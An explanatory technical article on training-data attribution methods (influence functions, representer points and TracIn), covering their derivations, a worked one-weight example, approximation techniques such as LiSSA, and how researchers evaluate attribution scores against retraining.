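# Influence Functions, Representer Points and TracIn: Tracing Predictions to Training Data, and the Limits of Scale

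## What it means to trace a prediction to training examples

Training-data attribution scores each example in a machine-learning model's training set for its contribution to the model's behaviour on one chosen example. Developers use the scores to explain mistakes, find wrong labels and decide which data to keep. Three methods shaped the subject for neural networks. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions from robust statistics. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed representer points, and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn.

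Yeh and colleagues used representer points to trace an image classifier's errors to particular training images. They had fine-tuned the classifier on Animals with Attributes, a set of labelled animal photographs. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most strongly against the label "antelope". Each of the four shows an antelope beside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and is labelled as the other animal. Training on such images teaches the model to suppress "antelope" for similar pictures. Yeh and colleagues suggested removing these images or allowing several labels per image.

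The explanation is plausible, but it rests on people looking at the images and finding that they make sense. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that such inspection is often subjective and unreliable, because two images can look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other. Only retraining the model without the four images can show whether the 12 errors would disappear, and much of the argument over attribution methods concerns how well their scores predict the result of such retraining.

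### Terms

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The loss measures how bad the network's output is on one example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on a single example.

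Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes the loss's curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

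A classifier passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer, called the final weight matrix, turns the last hidden activations into one score per class. These scores are the logits. A language model has one logit for each token that could come next. The test example is the example whose prediction we want to explain, even if it does not come from a test set.

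### A model with one weight

A model small enough to work out by hand makes these terms concrete. It has a single weight w and predicts wx for an input x. Its loss is half the squared error, and its training set has three points, written as (input, label): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, −1). Training minimises the mean loss plus a penalty of w²/3, which discourages large weights:

J(w) = ⅓ [½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 2)² + ½(w + 1)²] + w²/3

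The derivative is (6w − 4)/3 + 2w/3 = (8w − 4)/3, which is zero at w = 0.5. At that optimum, the three training points compare as follows.

| Training point | Prediction | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

Although training has finished, none of the gradients is zero. The first two points would fit perfectly at w = 1, so they pull the weight up, while the third would fit at w = −1 and pulls it down. The mean gradient over the three points is −1/3, which the penalty's gradient of +1/3 cancels. All three attribution methods use leftover gradients of this kind, though TracIn also uses gradients from earlier in training.

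On the test example, (1, 1), the model predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.125. The model has only one layer, so w is its last layer, x serves as the last hidden activation, and wx serves as the logit.

### Three questions behind the scores

"Which training examples are responsible for this prediction?" can mean several things, and the three methods answer different versions of it.

Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if a training example were removed. The exact change, called the leave-one-out effect, can be measured by retraining the model without that example and comparing the losses. Because this requires a separate retraining for every training example, Koh and Liang instead estimate the effect from the trained model. They calculate how its optimal parameters would shift if the example were given very slightly more or less weight in training.

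Representer points explain the trained model's logits, not its loss, and do not involve a hypothetical retraining. If the last layer was trained with a penalty on squared weights and has reached a point where its gradient is zero, each logit is exactly a sum of one term per training example. A term is large when the training example's last hidden activations resemble the test example's and the training example's loss is still sensitive to the logit.

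Each time stochastic gradient descent uses a training example, the loss on the test example changes slightly, and TracIn attributes that change to the training example. In the idealised version, where each step uses one example, the changes attributed to all the training examples add up to the total drop in the test example's loss over the course of training.

These answers can differ widely when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose a photograph appears twice. Deleting one copy will probably change almost nothing because the other remains, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero even if the pair matters a great deal. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it. Pruthi and colleagues count this difference against the removal question, which they call inferior when copies are present. That seems too strong as a general verdict, because the near-zero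 effect is what someone deciding whether to delete one file needs to know, even though it would mislead someone asking where the model learned a behaviour.

### Which sign means helpful

Throughout, a positive score means that a training example lowered the loss on the test example. Such an example is called a proponent, and one with a negative score is called an opponent. The leave-one-out effect is also positive for a proponent, because removing it raises the loss. In the one-weight model, the training point (1, −1) is an opponent because it moves the prediction for the test example away from its label. The other two points are proponents.

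Papers disagree on whether a positive score marks a helpful or a harmful training example. Koh and Liang define influence as the change in test loss when a training example gains weight, so a positive value marks a harmful example, and they add a minus sign to rank helpful images. Pruthi and colleagues write TracIn so that positive means helpful. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) print the TracIn formula with an extra minus sign, but their text still treats positive scores as marking proponents, or helpful examples. A reader who takes a formula from one paper and an interpretation from another can easily reverse the ranking.

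In the representer point method, a training example is excitatory if it raises a logit and inhibitory if it lowers it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), uses these words as synonyms for proponent and opponent, but they match only if the logit belongs to the correct class. An example that raises the logit of the predicted class helps if the prediction is right and harms if it is wrong. In the antelope case, the four images lowered the logit of the true class, so they are opponents.

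### How researchers test the scores

The most direct test compares scores with actual leave-one-out effects. The experimenter removes one training example, retrains the model, and measures the change in the test example's loss, then repeats this for other training examples and computes the correlation between predicted and measured changes. The result depends a good deal on which training examples are removed. In their best-known check on a neural network, Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86, but only over the 100 training points that their method had ranked as most influential, so the figure doesn't show how well the method does on the rest. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on a more recent attribution method, uses a more demanding test. It fixes 50 randomly chosen training examples before computing any scores, and averages the correlation over 487 test examples.

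Even a perfect correlation would cover only removals of one example at a time. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate a small classification problem with two neighbouring points near the decision boundary. Removing both changes the boundary completely, but removing either one hardly moves it, so leave-one-out scores would make both points look unimportant. In deep networks, random variation between training runs can also obscure the effect of a single example.

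Recovering mislabelled data is a test that takes much less computation, and all three founding papers used it. Experimenters give some training examples wrong labels, train a model on the corrupted set, and rank the training examples by self-influence, which is each example's score on its own loss. (For representer points, they rank by the size of each example's weight in the sum that gives the logit.) A mislabelled example tends to be an outlier that the model can learn to fit only by training on it, so it should rank near the top. The experimenters then report the share of wrong labels found in the first 10% of the list, the first 20%, and so on.

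This test's weakness is that it doesn't measure how one example affects another. For influence functions and TracIn, self-influence in effect measures the size of an example's own gradient, as *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out. A method could therefore do well on this test and still be wrong about which training images lie behind a given error. Gradient size also doesn't reliably indicate wrong labels. In the one-weight model, (1, −1) has the suspicious label, but the clean point (2, 2) has the larger gradient, 2 against 1.5, because its input is larger. The outcome can also depend on chance. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) trained 50 models on each of two small image sets with 10% of the labels wrong, and the share of wrong labels found varied widely between models.

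Other practical tasks have a similar drawback: it is often unclear how they relate to predicting the effects of retraining, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution for language models on data selection, toxicity filtering and fact tracing, found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines without attribution were sometimes good enough.

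Case deletion removes groups of training examples, rather than single ones, and retrains the model. For one test example, the experimenter deletes the top-scored proponents or opponents, retrains several times, and measures the average change in the model's score for the correct class. The score should fall when proponents are deleted and rise when opponents are deleted. A developer repairing a mistake would do something similar, since a repair usually involves more than one example. A common variant measures how often the deletion flips a correct prediction to a wrong one.

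Relabelling training examples is a stronger intervention than deleting them. *Datamodels* (2022) found that for half the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, giving wrong labels to 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction. Wrong labels add a new signal, so only a flip after deletion alone shows that the correct prediction needed those images.

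Case deletion tests only the top of the ranking, so it doesn't show whether the remaining scores are meaningful. Some methods favor training examples from the test example's own class, and case deletion can reward them for that bias rather than for attribution. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) follows earlier work in considering only same-class examples for removal, so that this bias does not decide the comparison. This restriction excludes opponents with a different label, such as the elephant picture with an antelope in it. Case deletion also requires retraining models separately for each test example.

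The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, avoids retraining separately for each test example. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it has since become the standard measure. The experimenter trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size (half the data, for instance). For a given test example, the attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the training examples in its subset. The Spearman correlation then compares the order of the predicted outputs with the order of the real ones, and the LDS is the average of this correlation over many test examples. The subsets don't depend on the test example, so the same models can be used for all of them. Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 models are needed. That is still a lot of training, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) considers retraining-based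 tests far too computationally demanding for tuning a method's settings in practice.

Adding up scores assumes that a training example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the subset. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows what this assumption misses. If either of two sources is enough to teach a fact, the first one added contributes everything and the second nothing, which no fixed pair of scores can express. Fixed scores also can't express the value of two facts that are useful only together. LDS tests every method by summing its scores, so it can rank methods by how well those sums predict, but it cannot show which methods would have handled such combinations.

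Randomness in retraining also lowers the LDS, even for a method that makes no errors. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that the measured Pearson correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). Here λ is the variance in a model's output due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of training runs averaged for each subset. They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, against 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. With the usual five runs per subset, the measured correlation on CIFAR-10 is about 77% of its true value, and with a single run it is less than half. On the language tasks, five runs bring it above 95%. Low scores on CIFAR-10 are therefore partly due to the test itself, and comparing scores across datasets is not very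 informative. They also show that two runs per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it.

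## Influence functions: from 1970s statistics to neural networks in 2017

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to one training example's weight in the loss. Statisticians developed this method in the 1970s for models with few parameters. In 2017, Koh and Liang made the derivative computable for neural networks and compared the estimates with the results of retraining.

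### Origins in robust statistics

Robust statistics studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the data's whole distribution and took what is essentially its first derivative, called the influence curve. To compute it, a statistician adds a tiny amount of probability ε at some value x and divides the resulting change in the estimate by ε. For a mean μ, the new estimate is (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the influence of x is x − μ. A single observation can therefore shift the mean by any amount if it is far enough away. The median's influence curve levels off, which is one reason statisticians call the median robust.

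Jaeckel had described a closely related idea, the infinitesimal jackknife, in a Bell Labs memorandum two years earlier. The ordinary jackknife leaves out each observation in turn and recomputes the estimate, while Jaeckel's version only lowers the observation's weight slightly. This amounts to evaluating the influence curve on the observed sample instead of the true distribution (*Machine Learning Assessment*, 2019). Rubinstein and Hopkins trace precursors to work by von Mises in the 1940s (*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, 2025).

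Regression analysts wanted to know which rows of a dataset most affected a fit. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to a least-squares estimate. Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, gave the result that Koh and Liang later cited as the source of their formula. This work was less closely tied to Hampel's theory than the shared name suggests. Cook (1986) thought the influence curve might hinder this kind of diagnosis more than help it, because the curve depends on the unknown true distribution. The neural-network version avoids this problem because it only reweights examples in the training set.

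These early datasets were tiny. A 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg fit a model with 10 parameters to 24 observations. At that size, inverting a matrix was easy, and an analyst could often check the answer by refitting the model.

### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the parameters are θ, and let R(θ) be the mean loss over the n training examples, plus any penalty on large weights. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. Now suppose one training example z gets a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and call the new optimum θ̂(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

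∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This equation is exact, but it gives no direct formula for θ̂(ε). If ε is small, though, the new optimum lies close to the old one, and a first-order expansion around θ̂ describes both gradients well. Write Δ for the parameter change θ̂(ε) − θ̂, and H for the Hessian of R at θ̂. Then

[∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0.

The first term, ∇R(θ̂), is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The term ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ is a product of two small quantities, ε and Δ, so it is negligible beside the others. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), or

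Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example has weight 1/n in the mean, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the parameters move by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). By the chain rule, a small parameter change alters the loss on the test example by its dot product with the test example's gradient. The estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive value marks a proponent. Koh and Liang's own quantity has the opposite sign and lacks the factor 1/n.

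The derivation assumes that θ̂ is a minimum, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Koh and Liang show that a small departure from this assumption does limited harm. They consider a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the loss's slope and curvature at the current point. If training stopped slightly early, a Newton step taken after reweighting z has two parts. One comes from the leftover gradient and is the same whichever example is reweighted, and the other is given by the influence formula. The scores can therefore still be useful for comparing training examples.

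H must also be positive definite, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. If it curves downwards in some direction, H may still have an inverse, but θ̂ isn't a minimum and the formula can predict a move the wrong way. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, which rules out both problems and leaves retraining only one optimum to find. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually break these assumptions because their losses often have flat or downward-curving directions and developers rarely train them to convergence.

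Finally, the change has to be small. Deleting an example reduces its weight from 1/n to zero, but the derivative gives the rate of change only at 1/n. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) separates two approximations in the formula, which treats the parameters as a linear function of the weight and the test loss as a linear function of the parameters. The estimated effect of removing a group is therefore always the sum of its members' scores, even when the true effect is different.

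### The formula on the one-weight model

The one-weight model is a convenient check because the estimate and the exact answer can each be written in one line. The derivative of its objective J is (8w − 4)/3, so the Hessian is 8/3 everywhere. At the optimum, w = 0.5, the gradient for the test example (1, 1) is −0.5. The estimated effect of removing a training point with gradient g is ⅓ × (−0.5) × ⅜ × g, or −0.0625g. For the exact effect, we drop the removed point's loss from J and leave the penalty and the other two points' weights of ⅓ unchanged.

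| Removed point | Change in w, estimated | Change in w, exact | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.063 | −0.071 | +0.031 | +0.038 |
| (2, 2) | −0.250 | −0.500 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| (1, −1) | +0.188 | +0.214 | −0.094 | −0.084 |

The signs and the order are right for all three points, but the estimate for (2, 2) is a third of the true value because the approximations of the weight change and the test loss both add error. The point (2, 2) has a large input, so it supplies 4/3 of the total curvature of 8/3. Removing it halves the curvature, so the weight moves twice as far as predicted, from 0.5 to 0 instead of to 0.25. The influence formula doesn't account for this because it uses the Hessian of the full training set. Even with the correct change in w, following the slope of the test loss at w = 0.5 gives a rise of only 0.25. The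 loss gets steeper as w falls, which adds the other 0.125.

Statisticians call an example's share of the curvature its leverage, h. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct the estimated parameter change by multiplying it by 1/(1 − h). For (2, 2), h is ½, so the factor is 2, which gives exactly the right change in w. The other two points each have a leverage of ⅛, so their factor is only 8/7. This rescaling is equivalent to a Newton step on the loss without the removed example. For a quadratic loss like this one, that step gives the new optimum exactly.

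In models that are linear in their inputs, such as this one and logistic regression, the leverages add up to at most the number of parameters. The typical leverage is therefore tiny when there are far more examples than parameters, and the plain formula works well, but the leverage may not be tiny when there are as many parameters as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on five image, text and audio datasets, training logistic regression on fixed features and removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Plain influence functions typically underestimated the effect of a removal, while the rescaled version stayed close to the actual effect. Their theoretical paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, quantifies this gap for logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs with many more examples than dimensions, a simplified setting. When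 one example is removed from a model with d parameters, the influence function's average error in the parameters is roughly √d times the Newton step's.

Errors in the size of an estimated effect matter less to someone who only wants a ranking. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of related training examples for each of five datasets, with up to a quarter of the data in a group, and retrained logistic regression without each group. The errors were often large, but the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The estimates usually understated the effect, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The one-weight model has the same exception. Removing (1, −1) moves w towards the value that fits the test example, where the loss flattens out, so a straight-line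 estimate overstates the gain. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the close correlation doesn't hold.

### What the inverse Hessian adds

Dividing by the curvature rescales every score equally when a model has a single weight, but it can reverse a score's sign when there are more. For example, suppose a model has two weights, the test example has the gradient (1, 1), and a training example has the gradient (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.5, which suggests that the training example is a proponent. If the training loss curves steeply along the first weight, with a second derivative of 4, and gently along the second, with 0.25, then including the inverse Hessian gives 1/4 − 0.5/0.25 = −1.75, which makes the training example an opponent.

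This happens because the other training examples strongly constrain the first weight, so removing one example hardly moves it. They constrain the second weight only weakly, so a small pull on it has a large effect, and in this case that pull increases the loss on the test example. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring how strongly the remaining data resist the removal of an example.

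They showed what this does in practice with a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. If the labels y are +1 and −1 and σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability, the score of a training image x, leaving out the factor 1/n, is

y_test · y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_testᵀH⁻¹x.

The two σ terms are the probabilities the model gives to the wrong label on the test image and on the training image. A training image that the model confidently classifies correctly therefore has almost no influence, however similar it looks to the test image. When Koh and Liang left out the term for the training image, many images with almost no real influence received large scores.

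Leaving out H⁻¹ caused a different error, in which every training 7 appeared helpful to a test 7 and every 1 appeared harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and the sign of the score then depends only on the labels. The full formula found many harmful 7s. Koh and Liang print one of them beside the test image. A person would recognise both as 7s, but they are very different as inputs to the model, and training on one lowers the probability the model assigns to the other being a 7. Nearest-neighbour search on the pixels would also miss such an image.

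### Avoiding the inverse

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a quintillion entries, as Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, points out, and no data centre could store it. Koh and Liang avoid it by noticing that the formula needs only one vector,

s_test = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂).

Each training example's score is then the dot product of s_test with that example's gradient, divided by n. Solving for s_test is the computationally heavy step, but each test example needs only one solve, and the result applies to the whole training set. In the one-weight model, s_test is −0.5 × ⅜ = −0.1875, and multiplying it by each gradient and dividing by 3 reproduces the estimates in the table.

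**Hessian-vector products.** To find s_test without H, an algorithm needs to be able to multiply H by a vector. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, starts from the fact that the Hessian describes how the gradient changes. Moving the parameters a short distance r along a vector v changes the gradient by about rHv, so

Hv ≈ [∇R(θ + rv) − ∇R(θ)] / r.

Two gradient computations therefore approximate the product without forming the matrix. However, a large r makes the approximation poor, and a small r loses precision because it requires subtracting two nearly identical numbers. Pearlmutter avoided this by taking the limit as r goes to zero. He differentiated each line of the gradient calculation along v, which gives a new calculation that outputs exactly Hv and takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

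Conjugate gradients can find H⁻¹v using only products of H with vectors. The function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt has gradient Ht − v, so if H is positive definite, the function's minimum is at t = H⁻¹v. Conjugate gradients is a standard method for minimising such a function, and each step takes one Hessian-vector product. With exact arithmetic it needs at most as many steps as there are parameters, but in practice users stop much sooner. How soon they can stop depends on the ratio between the steepest and gentlest curvature. Rahimi notes that this ratio is notoriously bad in deep networks, so a run that stops early may return a poor answer. His own algorithm solves the system exactly, with work that grows linearly with a network's depth but with the cube of its layer size, so it suits very deep, narrow networks rather than the wide ones in common use.

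**LiSSA.** Each step of conjugate gradients also passes through the entire training set. Koh and Liang's faster option came from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who called it LiSSA, for linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm. It rests on a series for the inverse,

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

which holds when all the eigenvalues of H, its curvatures along its principal directions, lie above 0 and at or below 1. Applied to a vector v, the series becomes a short rule to repeat: start with u = v, then keep replacing u with v + (I − H)u. The saving comes from using the Hessian of a single randomly drawn example at each step in place of H. The individual steps are noisy but correct on average, and averaging several runs reduces the noise.

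In the one-weight model, H is 8/3, which is so large that the terms of the series grow instead of shrinking. Multiplying the loss by 0.2 reduces the Hessian to 8/15 without moving the optimum, and the series then converges. Multiplying the partial sums by 0.2 undoes the scaling and gives successive estimates of H⁻¹ of 0.2, 0.293, 0.337 and 0.357, approaching the true value of 0.375. For a real network, nobody knows the right scale in advance, so Koh and Liang tuned it until the recursion converged.

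Agarwal and colleagues designed LiSSA to train convex models and described it as a form of gradient descent on a quadratic. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that its updates are identical to those of stochastic gradient descent from the same starting point. LiSSA therefore needs a step size, a batch size and a number of steps, as a training run does, and bad choices can ruin the result. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show that a small step size doesn't guarantee convergence if the batches are too small. They also show how to choose all three settings from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and the sum of its eigenvalues, both of which can be estimated using Hessian-vector products. Their recommendations range from about 150 steps for a small image classifier to 2,000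 for Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) warns that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

All these methods need a positive definite matrix. For a network that hasn't reached a minimum, Koh and Liang replace H with H + λI, where λ is a positive constant. This change, called damping, raises every eigenvalue by λ, so slightly negative ones become positive. It is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Klochkov and Liu caution that the negative eigenvalues of real networks are sometimes too large for modest damping to make them positive. They instead use the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation to H that has no negative eigenvalues.

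Damping also changes the scores. It makes little difference along steep directions but suppresses movement along gentle ones, where the inverse Hessian has the most effect. In the two-weight example, damping of 1 shrinks the score from −1.75 to −0.2. Damping of 10 changes it to +0.02, so the training example becomes a proponent again, as in the plain dot product. A heavily damped influence function is close to a plain gradient comparison, so a reader needs to know λ to tell which one a paper has tested. Smaller damping requires more computation, since the number of LiSSA steps that Klochkov and Liu recommend is roughly inversely proportional to λ.

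### Koh and Liang's experiments

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions hold. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 MNIST images from all ten classes and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then measured the leave-one-out effect of each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. With conjugate gradients, the estimates matched the measured changes closely. LiSSA was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 single-image steps, fewer steps in total than there were training images. A single run gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential images.

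They then turned to a convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. It hadn't converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian wasn't positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. The correlation of 0.86 between estimated and measured changes comes from this network.

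That result is weaker evidence about deep learning than it may seem, partly because it covers only the 100 top-ranked training images. The network also had just 2,616 parameters, a third as many as the logistic regression model, and Koh and Liang trained it on a tenth of MNIST to make the repeated retraining feasible. After removing an image, they continued training from the existing parameters for another 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch. This keeps the retrained network near the original, where a local approximation is most likely to be accurate, and leaves out the variation that comes from a fresh random start. The experiment does show that the formula can remain accurate despite a moderate lack of convergence and convexity, but later tests on deeper networks often found much poorer agreement.

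A third test concerned losses without a second derivative. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep the two classes a fixed margin apart, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the logit multiplied by the correct label of +1 or −1. This loss is two straight lines that meet at a kink. Its second derivative is zero on both sides, so it carries no information about how close an example is to the kink. On the MNIST 1s and 7s, the influence formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but computed the scores with a smooth curve in place of the kink,

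t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. With t = 0.001, the correlation with the measured changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95 over the 100 most influential images, and it was still 0.91 with t = 0.1. This matters for neural networks because many of them use ReLU activations, which have the same kind of kink. The experiment itself involved only a linear model.

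The remaining experiments tested whether the scores are useful. For the relabelling test, Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam dataset, flipped 10% of the labels at random, and trained logistic regression on the word counts. They then simulated a reviewer who inspects emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong label. Over 40 repetitions, this order recovered the flipped labels and the lost accuracy faster than inspecting emails at random or in order of highest training loss. The comparison with training loss is more informative because the loss can be computed without a Hessian. In logistic regression, self-influence depends on both the loss and how unusual the email's words are, so errors that can shift the model tend to score higher.

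In another case, the scores exposed a flaw in the training data. A logistic regression model predicted hospital readmission for about 20,000 diabetic patients described by 127 features. The original data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who hadn't been readmitted, leaving 4, of whom 3 had been, and the model began to misclassify many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But in the influence scores for a misclassified child, the four children in the training set scored 30 to 40 times as high in magnitude as any other patient. The three readmitted children were opponents, and the fourth was a proponent.

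Koh and Liang also used a version of the formula to design tiny changes to training images that flipped predictions, but they did this on an Inception image classifier with every layer frozen except the last. None of their comparisons with retraining used a network of ordinary size in which all the layers were trained. One reason is that measuring leave-one-out effects reliably takes a lot of computation. For GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, *LoRIF* needed 2,550 fine-tuning runs to measure the effects of removing just 50 training examples. Each of 50 random seeds required one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one example. GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, but it has more than 40,000 times as many parameters as the convolutional network of 2017.

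## Representer point selection, 2018

Influence functions need the inverse Hessian because they estimate how a model would change. Yeh and colleagues avoided that calculation by analyzing the trained model as it is, splitting each logit into a sum with one term per training example. They started from a theorem about kernel methods, an older family of models that predict by comparing an input with the training examples.

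### The classical theorem

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Each kernel defines a space of functions, along with a norm that measures the size of each function in it. Training a kernel method means finding the function in this space with the lowest loss on the training examples plus a penalty that grows with the norm. The space may have infinitely many dimensions, which makes the search look hopeless. But the representer theorem, which Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola put in a general form in 2001, guarantees that the best function is just a weighted sum of similarities to the n training examples:

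f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x).

This is because any candidate function is the sum of a part built from the training examples' kernel functions and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part doesn't affect the predictions for the training examples, so it can't lower the loss, but it adds to the norm. The best function therefore has no orthogonal part.

This doesn't apply directly to a neural network, which learns its own measure of similarity during training and rarely reaches a global minimum. Yeh and colleagues proved a version that holds for the last layer of any network, at any point where the gradient with respect to that layer is zero.

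### The last-layer version

Let hᵢ be the last hidden activations for training example i, and W the last layer's weights, so that the logits are Whᵢ. Suppose training minimises the mean loss plus λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is now the strength of this penalty, not damping. Write gᵢ for the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its logits. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to W is gᵢhᵢᵀ, so a zero gradient means

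(1/n) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0.

Solving for W gives

W = Σ αᵢhᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = −gᵢ/(2λn),

and multiplying both sides by the test example's activations completes the proof:

Wh_test = Σ αᵢ(hᵢ · h_test).

Some later accounts give a different formula for α. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) drops the minus sign, and Pruthi and colleagues take the derivative at the test example instead of the training example. With either change, the terms no longer add up to the logit.

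Each αᵢ has one entry per class. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the entry for the example's own label is (1 − p)/(2λn), and the entry for any other class is −p/(2λn), where p is the probability the model gives to the entry's class. Every entry approaches zero as the probability of the example's own label approaches 1.

In the many networks that end in a ReLU, whether an example is excitatory or inhibitory depends only on the sign of α, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Every training example of a class is excitatory for that class's logit, and every other example is inhibitory. Koh and Liang saw the same pattern, for the same reason, when they left the inverse Hessian out of the calculation for their digit classifier. Representer points computed this way can't reveal an example that harms predictions for its own class.

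In the one-weight model, n is 3 and λ is ⅓, so each α is minus half the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For the test input x = 1, the sum is as follows.

| Training point | Derivative of loss | α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (2, 2) | −1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The contributions add up to the model's prediction of 0.5, but they are not the effects of removing the points. Subtracting the contribution of (2, 2) would leave a prediction of −0.5, but retraining without that point gives 0, because the other two alphas change to 0.5 and −0.5.

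### Refitting a network that is already trained

Most trained networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their developers may have used a different penalty, or none, and the gradient is rarely close to zero. Retraining the whole network with the right penalty could change its behavior, so Yeh and colleagues refit only the last layer, training it to imitate the original network.

The procedure starts by running every training example through the network and storing the last hidden activations and class probabilities. An optimiser then adjusts the last layer, starting from the original weights, to minimise the cross-entropy between the stored probabilities and the new ones, plus λ‖W‖². This problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Without the penalty, the best solution would reproduce the original probabilities exactly. A small λ keeps the refitted layer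 close to that solution but can slow convergence.

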